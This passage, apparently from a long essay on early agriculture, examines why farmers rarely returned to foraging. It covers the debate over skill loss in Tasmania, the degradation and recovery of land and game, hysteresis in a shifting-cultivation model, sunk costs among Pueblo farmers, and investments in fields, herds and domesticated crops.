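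Some of this difference was a loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became slightly finer, as the model predicts for simpler skills. Fish bones disappear by about 3,800 years ago. Most archaeologists think this means people stopped fishing, but one critic thinks the bones came from the stomachs of seals.

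Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which leaves about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 without older people. With 800 learners, the model predicts decline in any skill whose *α*/*β* is above about 7.3. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians belonged to a network of learners that reached into Australia.

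In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, the anthropologist Dwight Read (2006) objected that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they had to do. Skills take time to learn, and people may drop one that is no longer worth the effort. Read thinks skills are more likely to disappear because people change their technology or how they get food than because they have too few experts to copy.

In his 2006 reply, Henrich took a sample of foraging peoples, counted the parts in each one's most complex tools, and compared the total with the number predicted from its climate. The Tasmanians had a total of 7, against a prediction of 27.4. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, had 6 against 14.6. The people of Groote Eylandt, an island with the same climate score as the Tiwi's, had kept in touch with the mainland and came close to their prediction.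 The Andaman Islanders, however, exceeded theirs. Henrich suggests that they learned from visitors from Asia, but admits he has little evidence for this.

Given these comparisons, climate is unlikely to explain the Tasmanians' simple tools. The tools may still have been adequate, as Read claims, because a spear with fewer parts may kill enough wallabies. Henrich responds more convincingly to the idea that people had weighed up the effort of learning. He argues that if nobody on the island made boomerangs, a young Tasmanian could not know whether learning to make one was worth the trouble.

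In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copied only a parent, or copied whatever most people did, larger populations were no more skilled. Vaesen and colleagues also object that people can make up for poor teachers by practising more. A group that has become worse at net fishing can keep its nets and accept a smaller catch, or eat more of something else, instead of switching to a simpler method.

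In 2004, Henrich tried to account for learning from parents with a second version of the model, in which some people copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. Change is slower in this version, but the critical number stays the same. This result holds only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy a parent. If they lose as much as people who copy an expert, and half of all learners copy a parent, a skill with an *α*/*β* of 7 needs about 380,000 learners instead of 616. Hardly any foragers could have kept such a skill. Parents have years to teach, so the true loss probably lies between these extremes, but the model's thresholds are too uncertain to apply to a real village.

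Later exchanges did not settle the matter. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues accused Vaesen and colleagues of misunderstanding the research and ignoring much of the evidence. Vaesen and colleagues' *Reply to Henrich et al* called the Tasmanian effect a red herring. According to a review quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, more than two-thirds of the tests so far do not support the idea that population size drives cultural complexity. Among foragers, the risk of food shortage predicts tool complexity better than population density does.

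But Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the predicted pattern in 40 farming and herding groups. Those with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. This supports a link between population size and skill among farmers, but farmers could gain tools for farming and herding and still lose the skills they needed to live without crops.

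Read and Henrich disagree about Tasmania, but both of their accounts suggest that early farmers would lose those foraging skills. Read expects a loss when people change how they get food, and Henrich expects one when fewer people learn a skill. Both changes happened among early farmers. The accounts differ more over recovery. In Henrich's model, a small isolated band may reinvent a difficult skill many times and lose it each time. If Read is right, people will make the effort to relearn it once they need it.

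The Tasmanians are also evidence that losing skills does not completely prevent people from foraging. Whatever they lost, they lived entirely on wild food for some ten thousand years after the sea cut them off. The loss may have reduced the number of people the island could support by foraging, since with better tools there might have been more than 4,000 of them.

### What farmers forgot and what they kept

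People who took up farming seldom gave up wild food at once. As long as some of them still foraged, like the 80 in the valley, children could learn from them. None of the 40 societies in Koster and colleagues' sample lives by foraging alone, and many of the hunters come from peoples who farm. The Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon, who number about 12,000, grow rice and maize in forest clearings and also hunt, fish, gather and work for wages, according to *Schooling, Local Knowledge and Working Memory*. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* cites a study finding that the Tsimane' have acquired most of their skills, including those for producing food, by age 20.

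Even so, *Global trends of local ecological knowledge and future implications*, a research review, reports that studies generally find rural people losing their knowledge of wild species, though not every kind of it. The clearest losses were in knowledge of how to use plants, especially as medicine, but researchers had also studied these uses the most.

Measuring a loss over time requires going back to the same communities, but many studies instead compare different communities at one date. *Cultural change and loss of ethnoecological knowledge among the Isthmus Zapotecs* (Saynes-Vásquez, Caballero and colleagues, 2013) compares three municipalities in southern Mexico that industry, commercial farming and schools had changed to very different degrees. The researchers interviewed 300 male heads of family and showed each of them dried plant specimens. This design makes it hard to separate what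 people have forgotten from what they never needed to know in that place. The study also leaves out women, who may know different plants.

These modern losses are a poor guide to how quickly early farmers forgot how to forage, because early farming villages had no schools, wage labour or shops. The Tsimane' have had increasing contact with the rest of Bolivia since the 1940s and schools since the 1950s. A child who spends the day in a classroom misses the chance to learn in the forest, whether or not the family grows crops.

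The speed of forgetting determines whether the loss of knowledge or population growth first prevented a return to foraging. A community that lost 1 per cent of its foraging knowledge a year would keep 78 per cent after 25 years and 37 per cent after a century. At the slower of the growth rates tried for the valley, its people took about 810 years to outgrow their wild food, and at that rate of forgetting almost all the knowledge would have gone long before then. But if 80 people went on foraging throughout, most of it could have survived until long after the population had outgrown the supply. Such survival is more likely wherever wild food remained a regular part of the diet.

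Many farming peoples also preserve some knowledge of famine foods, wild plants that they don't normally eat but turn to when a harvest fails. A girl who learns at 15 how to make a bitter root edible can still teach her grandchildren at 65, so the knowledge can survive gaps of about fifty years between famines. A village that stores its grain well may go longer than that without needing the root, and then nobody alive will have prepared it.

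Knowing famine foods is only part of knowing how to live by foraging. People eat these foods to get through a few bad months, often while saving seed for the next planting. Someone who knows them may not know where to find food in other seasons, or how to hunt well enough to feed a family all year.

### Relearning to forage

Lost knowledge does not always rule out a return to foraging. Suppose 160 workers in the valley give up farming and, as beginners, bring in a fifth less wild food than experienced foragers would. The valley's maximum yield drops from 900 units to 720, and its foraging capacity drops from 180 workers to 144. The 160 workers get 4.5 units each when they need 5, and some of them may die. Once they have learned to forage as well as experienced foragers, the valley can feed them all.

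They could avoid these deaths by leaving farming gradually. If 20 of them kept farming while the other 140 learned to forage, the valley would produce 840 units, 40 more than they need. Their lack of skill would endanger them only in the first few years, and keeping a few fields would be enough to protect them.

The loss is more serious if people cannot survive long enough to learn. If the main wild food is a poisonous seed and nobody knows how to treat it, every experiment risks a life, and the valley's other food may not support people while they experiment. People can also survive and never recover what they lost. Henrich cites reports that Banks Islanders in the Pacific forgot how to build canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island had begun to build them again, but the new canoes were crude and could not travel beyond the local islands. He admits that the evidence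 is not detailed enough to show why.

Relearning is easiest while some experts are still alive. If a village gave up hunting when its youngest skilled hunters were 20, it might have teachers for another forty or fifty years. Koster and colleagues' curve shows skill declining slowly over that period, but it describes people who kept hunting, and unused skills probably fade faster.

After the last expert has died, people need neighbours who still forage to learn from. Hunting with dogs spread quickly across Tasmania after Europeans brought dogs there, so the islanders could learn a new way of hunting when they had someone to copy. If they had ever fished, they then went nearly four thousand years without fishing while they had no contact with people who fished. But a teacher may not be enough. The Tasmanians refused fish in disgust when Europeans offered it, so they would have had to accept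 it as food before they had any reason to learn to catch it.

Learners also need time, and food while they learn. Koster and colleagues estimate that children raised as foragers reach 89 per cent of their eventual hunting skill by 18. At that rate, a community with good teachers could recover much of its foraging ability in about twenty years. A village that could keep farming some of its fields for that long would have a fair chance. People driven off their land by war or a failed harvest would have to feed themselves with the skills they already had.

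## Landscapes that no longer supported foraging

Even skilled foragers depend on what the land provides. The figure of 180 workers for the valley is based on woods and marshes that nobody has farmed. By the time the first farmers' descendants might have wanted to return to wild food, their families had spent centuries ploughing the best soil, grazing sheep among the trees and hunting deer. If the land then yielded less wild food, the valley could support fewer foragers. Some of this damage is permanent, though some repairs itself within a few years once people leave the land alone.

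### What farming did to wild food

A field replaces the wild plants that grew there. Farmers prefer deep, moist soil, which often supports the thickest stands of wild grain, roots or nut trees, so the first land they clear may be the land foragers would miss most. Herds affect a much larger area than fields. Sheep, goats and cattle eat grass and acorns that would otherwise feed game, and they eat tree seedlings, so young trees no longer replace old ones. Herders also burn woodland to get fresh grass. Lenton and Scheffer suggest that pasture in a once-forested region may persist because animals keep grazing it and the frequency of fires has changed. If so, trees may return once the herds leave and the old pattern of fire resumes.

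Permanent villages put steady pressure on game. When a band moves camp, the animals around the old camp have time to recover, but villagers hunt within the same few hours' walk every year. They tend to use up large animals first, because they provide the most meat and breed slowly. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people in the region consumed 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, more than half of the 2 million tonnes of mammals that an earlier study estimated for its forests in 2000. It describes the hunting of large and medium-sized mammals near villages as probably unsustainable.

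*Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared the mammals now living at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those that a model predicts once lived there. The summed body weight of the species at an average site has fallen from a predicted 390 kilograms to 90. The drop reflects the loss of mostly large species, but it does not measure how much meat the forest holds. Modern losses like this one also involve guns, roads and markets, so early farmers with bows probably emptied their surroundings more slowly.

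Clearing and ploughing can also expose soil to rain, which washes it downhill. The evidence for this among the first farmers is thin. ScARF's *Environmental evidence for the Mesolithic-Neolithic transition*, part of a research framework for Scottish archaeology, describes a claim, based on the amount of potassium in three peat deposits, that erosion near Oban peaked between about 5,500 and 4,000 years ago, when farming appeared there. Salt mainly damages irrigated land in dry regions, like the Sumerian fields in Wright's example. It ruins the crop before it affects wild food elsewhere, so it may push people out of farming without giving them anywhere to forage. Archaeologists have proposed that people in Peru's Ica valley returned to wild food after their fields failed.

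How fast game recovers depends mostly on how fast it breeds. Suppose hunters cut each species to a tenth of its former number and then stop. Rabbits whose numbers double every year need a little over three years to recover. Deer that increase by 20 per cent a year need about 13, and a large animal that increases by 3 per cent needs 78. Real populations take longer, because growth slows as they fill their range. White-tailed deer in North America have recovered over the past century to about their numbers before European colonization, according to *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023).

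The times below are rough and vary with climate, but the differences between them are large enough to matter.

| What the land lost | Time to recover | What can prevent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Edible weeds and grasses | 1 to 5 years | Continued ploughing or grazing |
| Rabbits, hares and game birds | 3 to 10 years | No survivors close by |
| Deer and wild pigs | A decade to a century | Continued hunting |
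| Nut trees that bear well | 10 to 50 years | Fire, or animals eating the seedlings |
| Mature forest | One to several centuries | Repeated clearing |
| Soil free of salt | Years to centuries | Too little fresh water to wash the salt down |
| Lost topsoil | Thousands of years | Continued erosion |
| Extinct species | Never | |

Topsoil recovers slowly because new soil often forms at less than a tenth of a millimetre a year. At that rate, a slope that has lost 20 centimetres of soil needs more than 2,000 years to replace it.

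### How much land people had changed

For the widest survey of these changes, *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (2019), the ArchaeoGLOBE Project collected 711 questionnaires from 255 archaeologists about the regions they studied. The project divided all the continents except Antarctica into 146 regions and chose ten dates between 10,000 years ago and 1850. For each date, the archaeologists estimated how much of a region's land people used for foraging, herding and two kinds of farming. The project classed a use as "common" if it covered 1 to 20 per cent of the land and "widespread" if it covered more.

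By these estimates, foraging was not widespread in 40 per cent of regions 8,000 years ago, in 63 per cent 3,000 years ago and in 73 per cent by 1850. Continuous cultivation, which leaves little room for wild plants, was common in only 12 regions 6,000 years ago but in 65 by 2,000 years ago. The project concluded that foragers, farmers and herders had largely transformed the planet by 3,000 years ago. In 27 regions, continuous cultivation became common more than a thousand years earlier than in the land-use reconstruction that climate scientists use most.

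The project describes the replacement of foraging as "largely irreversible over the long term", but adds that local reversals occurred in many regions. It also argues that as land filled up, people were less able to switch between ways of getting food. But the survey does not measure how much wild food the land could still have supplied, so it would record the same decline whether people stopped foraging in a wood still full of game or in one where the game had gone. The term "transformed" also covers changes that foragers made themselves. Foraging was still widespread in 37 per cent of regions 3,000 years ago.

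The answers are expert judgements of uneven quality. Contributors reported less expertise and poorer data for parts of Africa, Southeast Asia and South America. The organizers also relied on their own professional networks, which were mainly English-speaking. These weaknesses affect regional dates more than the overall trend, which appears across most of the world.

### Stable and unstable niches

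Biologists call it niche construction when living things alter their own surroundings or those of other species. Beavers do it by building dams, and foragers do it by burning dry grass to encourage new growth or tending a patch of useful plants. If changing the land were enough to make people dependent on farming, foragers who managed their land would have become farmers far more often.

Rowley-Conwy and Layton (2011), in *Foraging and farming as niche construction*, argue that many forager niches can last indefinitely because forager numbers are usually stable. When such a niche does break down, it usually gives way to another form of foraging. They think that in the Near East an abrupt change of climate upset a stable and fairly crowded forager niche, which became a farming niche because some local plants and animals happened to have suitable traits. Farmers then multiplied and carried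 their crops and herds into new areas, with severe effects on the people, animals and plants already there. A farming niche may come close to stability for a time, but they see little sign of lasting stability in the past 11,000 years.

On this view, farmers' changes to the land are so hard to undo because the number of farmers keeps rising. Foragers may burn the same hillside for a thousand years, whereas farmers with growing families need another hillside each generation.

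The contrast is probably too sharp. If Tallavaara and Jørgensen are right that forager populations boomed and crashed, those populations were stable only on average. Foragers could also deplete their game, which may be one reason they widened their diets before farming began. *Abundance or stress?* describes how people in the southern Levant shifted from large animals to smaller ones that were harder to catch, and from fallow deer to gazelle. Overhunting is one of two competing explanations for these shifts. *The Anthropocene condition* describes how depletion can reinforce itself, because the skills people gain in using less favoured species let them deplete those species too. Some foragers may therefore have been unable to return to their ancestors' diet.

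### A forest with two stable states

In much of the tropics, farmers clear a patch of forest, burn the felled trees, grow crops for a season or two and then let the forest return. This practice, called shifting cultivation, can last for thousands of years, but it can also fail suddenly. *Resilience and Alternative Stable States of Tropical Forest Landscapes under Shifting Cultivation* (Magnuszewski, Ostasiewicz and colleagues, 2015) uses a model to show how.

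The landscape in the model has 100 patches. In each step, farmers try to clear a fixed number of them, which the researchers call agricultural pressure. A cleared patch gives one crop and then lies fallow. Fallow patches turn into young forest, which grows through five stages to old growth. The number that can regrow in one step is

*R* = *r*0 + *r* × *F*,

where *r*0 is regrowth from seed that arrives from outside, *F* is a score for the condition of the local forest, and *r* is the strength of the local forest's effect on regrowth. Old forest adds more to the score than young forest does. The more forest there is, the faster the fallows can recover, and the less there is, the slower.

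Land always ends up forested when farmers clear few patches, and as scrub, fallow and poor fields when they clear many. With an intermediate amount of clearing, either state can last, and which one the land is in depends on its past.

In one example based on Borneo, *r* is 0.3, farmers clear 19 patches each step, and the forest score holds steady at 88.5. Old growth on every patch would score 500, so these farmers already keep their forest young. Then a disaster such as a fire or hurricane destroys 70 per cent of the forest, and the score drops to about 27. The published figures imply that *r*0 is 10, so about 18 patches can now regrow each step while the farmers still clear 19. The forest shrinks further, regrowth slows again, and the score settles at 14.29. The farmers then cut all the young scrub as soon as it appears.

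The forest can recover only if the farmers clear at most 14.29 patches, about a quarter fewer than they cleared safely before the disaster. The earlier model of the valley did not have this hysteresis. The danger of collapse also grows as farmers clear more. In another Borneo case, clearing enough to get the largest harvest halved the share of the forest that a disaster could destroy without causing a collapse.

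In the model's collapsed state, farmers get poor crops from young scrub, so they would find it hard to clear slightly less land. But if everyone stopped farming, the land would return to forest, which is the model's only stable state when nobody clears land. People would still need food while the forest grew back.

Real land may recover less easily than it does in the model by Magnuszewski and colleagues, which leaves out soil erosion and the loss of animals that spread seeds. They also had no field data for the regrowth rate *r*. They cite places in Madagascar and Bolivia where grassland has replaced forest. Such grassland could last after the farmers have left if it burns often enough to kill tree seedlings. The model also tracks trees and crops but not game, which can take longer to return than the trees.

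### Extinction in Madagascar

Madagascar once had giant lemurs, hippopotamuses, giant tortoises and elephant birds, which were flightless and far larger than ostriches. Their populations collapsed around 1,000 years ago, and all of them later died out. Foragers there can never hunt these animals again, even if the human population shrinks and the forest grows back.

*Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (Godfrey, Klukkert and colleagues, 2025) compares four explanations for the extinctions. The first human hunters may have killed the animals off soon after arriving, or drought may have killed them. A third possibility is that drought and hunting weakened the populations in turn, with wildfires and cattle adding to the damage later. Godfrey and colleagues prefer the fourth explanation, that the main cause was the arrival of farming and herding.

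Stone tools from a rock shelter in the far north suggest that foragers were on the island more than 4,000 years ago, so people and large animals seem to have lived there together for some 3,000 years. Villages with crops and livestock appeared in the north about 1,300 years ago, a few centuries before the animals' collapse. Stalagmites in a north-western cave show that grasses replaced woody plants between about 1,100 and 1,000 years ago, while rainfall barely changed. The most likely cause is people clearing and burning the land. In the dry south-west, a drought that began about 1,600 years ago probably reduced the animals before farmers came, but the same species had survived similar droughts in the past.

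Godfrey and colleagues also explain why hunting could have increased after people had other food. Foragers who depend on an animal have a reason to leave some alive, while herders who eat wild meat only as an extra have less to lose when it runs out. Herding also lets the human population grow.

Other researchers think people reached Madagascar little more than 1,000 years ago. They attribute the supposed cut marks on older bones to natural causes or careless excavation. If they are right, the first people, the first herds and the collapse came close together, and rapid overhunting becomes plausible again. Godfrey had helped propose the farming explanation, so this review partly assesses her own idea. The cave record is the strongest evidence that farming changed the land, but it cannot show what killed each species.

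Losing these animals permanently removed one source of food from the island, though people could still forage by fishing, gathering plants and hunting smaller animals. Britain similarly lost the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, in the Bronze Age, as Evans (2015) discusses in *Disappearance Beyond Recall*.

### If everyone tried to live on wild meat today

Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that the world's wild land mammals weigh about 22 million tonnes in total. Livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, nearly thirty times as much. For the wild mammal estimate, they collected population figures for 392 species and used a statistical model to estimate the numbers of about 4,400 others.

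If people killed every wild land mammal, and half of each animal were edible at 1,500 kilocalories per kilogram, the total would be 16.5 trillion kilocalories. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is about 2,010 kilocalories each, less than one day's food if an average person needs 2,300. If hunters instead took a fifth of the animals each year, each person would get enough food for about four hours a year.

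The edible share and the energy content are assumptions, and the animals' total weight is uncertain. Greenspoon and colleagues give a range of 13 to 38 million tonnes, enough to feed everyone for between half a day and a day and a half. Critics led by Luca Santini multiplied local animal densities by the area each species lives in and got 55 million tonnes from just 158 species, enough for about two days. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) responded in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method overstates the total because researchers usually count animals where they are plentiful. For eastern grey kangaroos, the method implies a population of twenty for every person in Australia.

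These figures come from a world already changed by farming, so they don't measure how much game the same land might hold if farmers left it. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* cites an estimate that works out at roughly 240 million tonnes of live animals before the great extinctions of large mammals. It argues that such estimates are very uncertain and may be too low. Even 240 million tonnes would feed today's population for less than ten days.

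Wild meat can still be an important food where people are few. Villagers at 49 sites in tropical forests ate an average of about 42 kilograms each a year, although the amount varied greatly between sites, according to *Wild meat consumption in tropical forests spares a significant carbon footprint*. But the total live weight of the world's wild land mammals is less than 3 kilograms per person worldwide, so hunting them could provide only a tiny part of what eight billion people eat. This figure does not measure how many people foraging could feed, because it leaves out fish, birds and plants, and many foragers got most of their food from plants.

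### Where the land could still feed foragers

Farming did not always reduce wild food. Berries, hazel and fresh shoots grow better in a sunlit clearing than under closed forest. Deer come to eat the shoots, and hunters can wait for them at the edge. Foragers in many parts of the world burned vegetation to get the same effect. Villagers living among a few small fields and many old fallows might therefore have had more deer and nuts within reach than their ancestors had in unbroken forest. This benefit disappears when farmers crop every plot continuously instead of leaving land fallow for years.

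The first farmers in some regions also changed the landscape very little. Gron and Rowley-Conwy, in *Herbivore diets and the anthropogenic environment of early farming in southern Scandinavia*, note that researchers have found little evidence of widespread deforestation in the region between 3950 and 3500 BC, although people already had crops and livestock. For more than four centuries, any farmers who wanted to return to foraging would have found most of the forest still standing.

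In the valley, fields alone have a modest effect. Suppose that 320 farmers take up half the wild land, as in the earlier example, and that fewer farmers take up proportionally less. When the population reaches 158 workers, the 78 who farm have taken about an eighth of the land, and the remaining wild land can feed 158 workers. Lock-in therefore comes at 158 workers instead of 180, which is about 130 years sooner if the population grows by 0.1 per cent a year. If grazing and hunting also cut the yield of the remaining wild land by a third, lock-in comes at about 114 workers, more than 450 years sooner than at 180. Herds and hunting can therefore matter more than fields, because they affect land that nobody has ploughed.

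Part of this lock-in is temporary. If 150 workers gave up farming in the overgrazed valley, they would face years or decades of hunger, but the woods and game could later recover enough to feed them all. As with lost skills, the workers could protect themselves in the meantime by keeping some fields, provided they first gave up most of their herds. Waiting would help much less on an eroded hillside or on an island that had lost its largest animals.

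Recovered land would also do little to feed a population that has grown far beyond what foraging can support. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* reports about 1.4 tonnes of mammals per square kilometre in a forest that still has bears and wolves, nearly all of it deer and other hoofed animals. If hunters took a fifth of that each year, a square kilometre would provide about a quarter of one person's food, on the same assumptions about meat as before. At the density Guzmán and Weisdorf give for early farmers, nearly eight people per square kilometre or more, this meat would supply at most about 3 per cent of the population's food.

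## Labour tied up in fields, herds and crops

A field takes up land that once grew wild food, but it also saves its owners work. Someone has already felled the trees and dug out the stones, and nobody has to do it again while the field stays in use. A farmer who leaves to forage in the woods loses the benefit of that work, even if game is plentiful and she knows how to hunt.

### The forager and the heir

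Suppose foraging brings in 5 units of food a day and a cleared field brings in 6. The labour of clearing a field, spread over all the days a family expects to work it, is equivalent to 2 units of food a day. A forager who cleared a field would net only 4 units a day, so she does better to keep foraging. Her neighbour has the same skills and lives beside the same woods, but he does better to keep farming because he inherited a cleared field and gets the full 6 units.

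Foragers start to clear land only when foraging brings in less than 4 units, and farmers abandon their fields only when it brings in more than 6. Between 4 and 6, people go on doing what they did before. This pattern is called hysteresis, and it can arise even when everyone reasons well. A run of bad years could therefore have led people to clear the first field. If foraging dropped to 3 units, clearing land would be worthwhile, and when the wild food recovered to 5, the people who had cleared it would keep farming.

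Having to clear land also gives the valley the hysteresis it lacked. Farming there began at 80 workers when clearing took nothing. If clearing takes 2 units, farming begins at 100 workers, because until then another forager adds at least 4. If the population later falls, the last farmers stay on their fields until only 80 workers remain. Between 80 and 100 workers, whether the valley has farmers depends on its past.

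The longer people expect to use a field, the less clearing it takes from each day's return. If the forager expected to farm it for twice as long, clearing would take 1 unit a day and she would do equally well either way. A band that moves every few months has little reason to clear land. Ownership rules matter too, because a family that expects to lose its field to others also has little reason to clear one.

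A cleared field gives a reason to stay only to as many people as can work it. If a farmer has two children and the field needs only one, the other faces the same choice as a forager and would be expected to forage, unless the woods are already crowded. Past labour can therefore explain why existing farmers stayed on the land, but not why their numbers grew.

### Sunk costs among the Pueblo

The heir would commit the sunk-cost fallacy if he stayed because of his family's past work on the field, even though leaving would make him better off from then on. If salt cut the field's yield to 4.5 units, he should go back to the woods, however hard his grandfather had worked to clear the field.

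Janssen, Kohler and Scheffer (2003), in *Sunk-Cost Effects Made Ancient Societies Vulnerable to Collapse*, argue that sunk-cost mistakes made some ancient societies more fragile. They cite many studies in which people considered past investment when deciding what to do next. In a summary under the same title, Scheffer, Janssen and Kohler (2005) add that groups tend to stick to a failing course even more than individuals do, perhaps because people like to agree with their peers.

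Their model follows a renewable resource, such as soil fertility or firewood, around a settlement:

d*R*/d*t* = *gR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *cH* × *R*/(*R* + *h*) + *i*.

Here *R* is the amount of the resource, *g* is its fastest growth rate and *K* is the most the land can hold. *H* is the number of people, *c* is the most one person can use, and *h* is the value of *R* at which each person uses half that much. The term *i* is whatever comes in from outside, for example by trade. People start to leave when *R* falls below a critical level, which Janssen and colleagues assume is lower where people have invested more in buildings.

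As an invented example, let *g* be 1, *K* 100, *h* 10, *c* 0.1 and *i* zero. If people leave once the resource drops below 60, the settlement levels off at 280 people, and if they leave only below 50, it levels off at 300. If they stay until the resource drops below 30, the settlement never levels off. Once there are more than about 302 people, the resource shrinks faster than it can regrow and collapses, and it cannot recover until fewer than 100 people remain.

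Baller, who wrote a description of the model at Arizona State University, points out that the equation contains no sunk-cost effect. The effect enters only through the lower resource level at which people leave. But people with solid houses and good fields nearby also have a sensible reason to put up with more scarcity than people with a few huts. The model would predict the same collapse whether they stayed for that reason or because of sunk costs.

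The evidence comes from Pueblo farmers in what is now the south-western United States, who built both hamlets of a few households and much larger villages. Tree rings in the building timber show when people cut the wood, and researchers can compare those dates with each year's productivity. In the hamlets, people built mainly in years when productivity was at or above its long-term average. Villagers kept building in poor years too, as the sunk-cost hypothesis predicts.

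The villagers may still have been right to build. Old roofs needed new beams whatever the harvest, and a large village was safer when there was fighting. To show that building was a mistake, researchers would also need to know how well the villagers could have lived elsewhere, which tree rings do not record. Janssen and colleagues accept that researchers would have to examine more archaeological records to learn how general the effect was.

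Later research has not settled the question. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, studied tree felling in the region over eight centuries and five social upheavals. Before four of the five upheavals, the number of trees people felled each year became more like the previous year's number. This could mean that people were increasingly acting out of habit and ignoring the climate, but habit would not explain why the yearly swings also grew larger. In most periods, felling also followed the conditions for growing maize more and more closely, although only one of these correlations was statistically significant. The researchers still think sunk costs probably delayed the upheavals, but they did not test this. Bird, Bocinsky and Kohler (2021), in *Maize, Construction, and Population Changes*, proposed a more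 direct test, checking whether people at Mesa Verde moved away or kept building when the area suitable for maize shrank.

Even if the villagers did stay too long because of their buildings, that shows a reluctance to leave their village, not a reluctance to give up farming. The last farmers in the northern part of the region left in the late thirteenth century, moved south and south-east, and farmed there.

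### Fields, terraces and houses

Felling trees was probably a small part of the work of making a field. *Forest Clearance in the Stone Age* (Iversen, 1956) describes Danish experiments in which a polished stone axe could fell a tree 30 centimetres thick in half an hour. If a hectare had 400 such trees, one person could fell them all in 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days. A forager who gathers 5 units of wild food a day would give up 125 units in that time. Spread over ten years of 200 working days each, the loss is about 0.06 units a day, far below the 2 units in the example. Even if removing roots and stones and building fences took ten times as long as the felling, the total loss would be only about 0.7 units a day, and the forager would do better to clear the land.

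Farmers could kill a tree without felling it by stripping its bark, as Halstead notes in *Forest clearance and land use by early farmers in Europe*. Grinding a flint axe smooth takes around 60 hours, as long as felling 120 trees, according to The Past's *Testing times*. But people could carry an axe with them, and it was useful to foragers too.

Work done after a field was cleared could make it much more valuable. Evidence from weeds and the chemistry of ancient grain suggests that many early farmers in Europe kept permanent plots, tended them intensively and probably manured them. A family that left such a plot would lose years of soil improvement as well as the few weeks of work spent felling trees.

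Geographers and archaeologists call lasting improvements to land "landesque capital". The economist Amartya Sen introduced the term in 1959 for investments that raise the yield of land without replacing labour, such as irrigation, fertiliser and pest control (Reese-Taylor, Vázquez López et al., 2022, *The Development of Landesque Capital in the Maya Lowlands*). In the 1980s the geographer Harold Brookfield restricted it to permanent improvements and stressed that the people who make them must be able to control the results.

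Terraces, for example, hold soil on a slope and catch water and nutrients, so the people who inherit them have less work to do. Quintus and Allen (2023), in *Niche Construction and Long-Term Trajectories of Food Production*, report that terraces can attract new farmers even after the original farming has stopped. In Hawaii, farmers built stone walls and earth banks across dry slopes, and modelling suggests that these slowed the wind and kept the soil moist. Plants in experimental mounds there yielded significantly more than plants on ground without mounds.

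People did not always make such investments deliberately. Reese-Taylor and colleagues describe how both foragers and farmers in the Amazon created fertile dark soil over generations, partly by accident, as organic waste from preparing food built up. Where land improves this way, people don't have to give up much at the start for their descendants to benefit, but those descendants still have something to lose by leaving.

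The largest works were built too late to explain why people first relied on crops. In the Maya lowlands, some people were getting more than a quarter of their diet from maize by some point between 2750 and 2050 BC. People there settled in permanent communities and invested in large public works at least a thousand years later, between about 1000 and 300 BC. In *Labour and landscapes*, Håkansson and Widgren found that people in nineteenth-century Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, made lasting investments in land only where farming was already the main source of long-term wealth. Both cases suggest that such investments strengthened a commitment to farming that people had already made.

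Houses and grinding stones are weaker reasons to stay with crops, because foragers such as the Natufians had stone houses and large mortars while they still lived on wild food. A family with a heavy grinding stone may not want to move, but they can use it for acorns as well as barley. Orchards are harder to give up at first, because a young olive tree takes several years to bear fruit and anyone who leaves before then gets nothing for their work. But once the trees are mature, foragers can come back each autumn for the fruit.

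### Herds as capital that can move

Unlike a field, a herd can move and breed. A family can take its sheep to new pasture, and if it keeps a ram and enough ewes, lambs replace the animals it eats. The family can therefore stop growing crops and still produce food, as people in Britain seem to have done when they turned from cereals to herds and wild foods.

Suppose a family of five has 50 sheep weighing 40 kilograms each. On the same assumptions about meat as before, one sheep provides 30,000 kilocalories and the whole herd would feed the family for about 130 days. If the herd grows by a quarter each year and the family eats only the increase, the meat feeds them for about a month a year. Milk would add to this, but the family would still need wild food or grain for much of the year.

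A herd could help people leave their fields, either by feeding them every year or by keeping them alive for a few months while they learned to forage. But if they ate the whole herd, they would have no animals left for the next bad winter. Herds also eat the plants that feed game, so families who left their crops and kept many animals might find too little wild food to replace the harvest.

### Crops that cannot sow themselves

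Domesticated cereals are non-shattering, meaning that their tough ears hold the ripe grain until harvest. Fuller, Allaby and Stevens (2010), in *Domestication as Innovation*, note that a single mutation is often enough to cause this. The plant then depends on people to separate and sow its grain, but farmers can wait to harvest until nearly all of it is ripe. With a mixed crop, they had to choose between harvesting early, before some grains had filled, and harvesting late, after others had fallen.

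The crop's dependence on people did not force anyone to keep farming, but it could make farming harder to resume after a family gave it up. On an abandoned plot of half-domesticated barley, the shattering plants would sow themselves, so a family that returned a few years later might still find some. The non-shattering plants would disappear, and stored seed gradually loses its ability to sprout, so the family would have to get non-shattering seed from neighbours who had kept farming. A cautious household might therefore keep sowing a small plot even if it preferred to forage.

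Fuller and colleagues describe two "traps" that came with these changes and added to farmers' work. The ears of wild-type cereals fall apart as they dry, but non-shattering ears stay whole, so farmers have to thresh them to free the grain and then winnow it to remove the chaff. Domesticated cereals also became taller and straighter, with fewer side shoots. Such plants do best in good soil without much crowding, so farmers had to keep the soil fertile. In China, this probably led to rice paddies, which took a lot of labour and did not appear before 4500 to 4000 BC.

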